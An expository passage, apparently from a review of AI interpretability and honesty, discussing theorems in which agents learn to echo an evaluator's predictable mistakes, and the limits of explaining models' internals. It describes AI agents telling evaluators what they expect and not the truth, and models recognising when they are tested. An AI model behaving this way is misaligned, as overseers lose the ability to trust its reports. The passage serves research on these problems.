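The trouble comes from the evaluator, the person or program that decides which answers are correct. Suppose an engineer rewards an agent for judging whether pieces of code work, but overlooks the same kind of subtle bug in 3% of the training examples. An agent that predicts the engineer's verdict earns the full reward, while an agent that honestly reports these bugs loses 3% of it. According to the first theorem, if the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent gives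 the evaluator's answers instead of its own. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the agent can't predict them.

The second theorem covers an engineer who makes no mistakes during training but would make some later, on harder code. A training method that selects agents only by capability may then produce an agent that predicts the engineer's verdicts rather than one that is honest.

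The second theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty by showing that the bad outcome is possible, but it does not establish how often training would produce that outcome. Real training favors some solutions over others that score equally well. Brown and Young's maze agents, for instance, had regular preferences that their training objective had not determined.

Several other assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in practice. The agent and the people share the same variables, so it is clear what a question refers to, and the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. An agent with very different concepts might have no honest answer to give. Trinh and colleagues' experiments suggest a simple case in which a CoinRun agent's internal state may not represent the coin at all.

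The theorems also concern facts about the environment, whereas "What would you do if the coin were somewhere else?" is a question about the agent, and an honest agent could still be wrong about what it would do. Developers could check its answers in levels they can build and reward it for accurate predictions, but this again would not show them how it answers about levels they never thought of.

The most important assumption to relax in looking for a solution is that training depends only on the agent's behaviour. The paper suggests that future methods could also base feedback on the agent's internals. If developers could tell from the network that an agent was predicting the evaluator, they could reject it even if its answers were perfect. But they would be relying on the same kinds of tools that misled people in Breakout and failed to reveal the shortcut in Pong.

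### How far people can rely on explanations now

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judge that nobody can yet reliably explain the outputs of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. This does not conflict with the success in Pong, because an agent that decides from a short list of distances is much easier to explain than a large network trained on text.

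*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a more recent review, similarly concludes that explanations of the mechanisms inside networks are often incomplete and hard to extend to large models, and that changing a mechanism may work in one setting but fail in another. According to the review, reliable control may still be possible despite these limits, but it needs further research.

An unreliable explanation can still be useful if people can test it. The explanations involving the tunnel in Breakout and the paddle in Pong both came from examining how an agent made its decisions, and researchers learned which to believe by changing the game. A suitable test may be harder to arrange for a large model that can recognise when it is being tested. A developer who turns to explanations because behavioural tests have become less trustworthy may therefore have no reliable way to check the explanations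 either.
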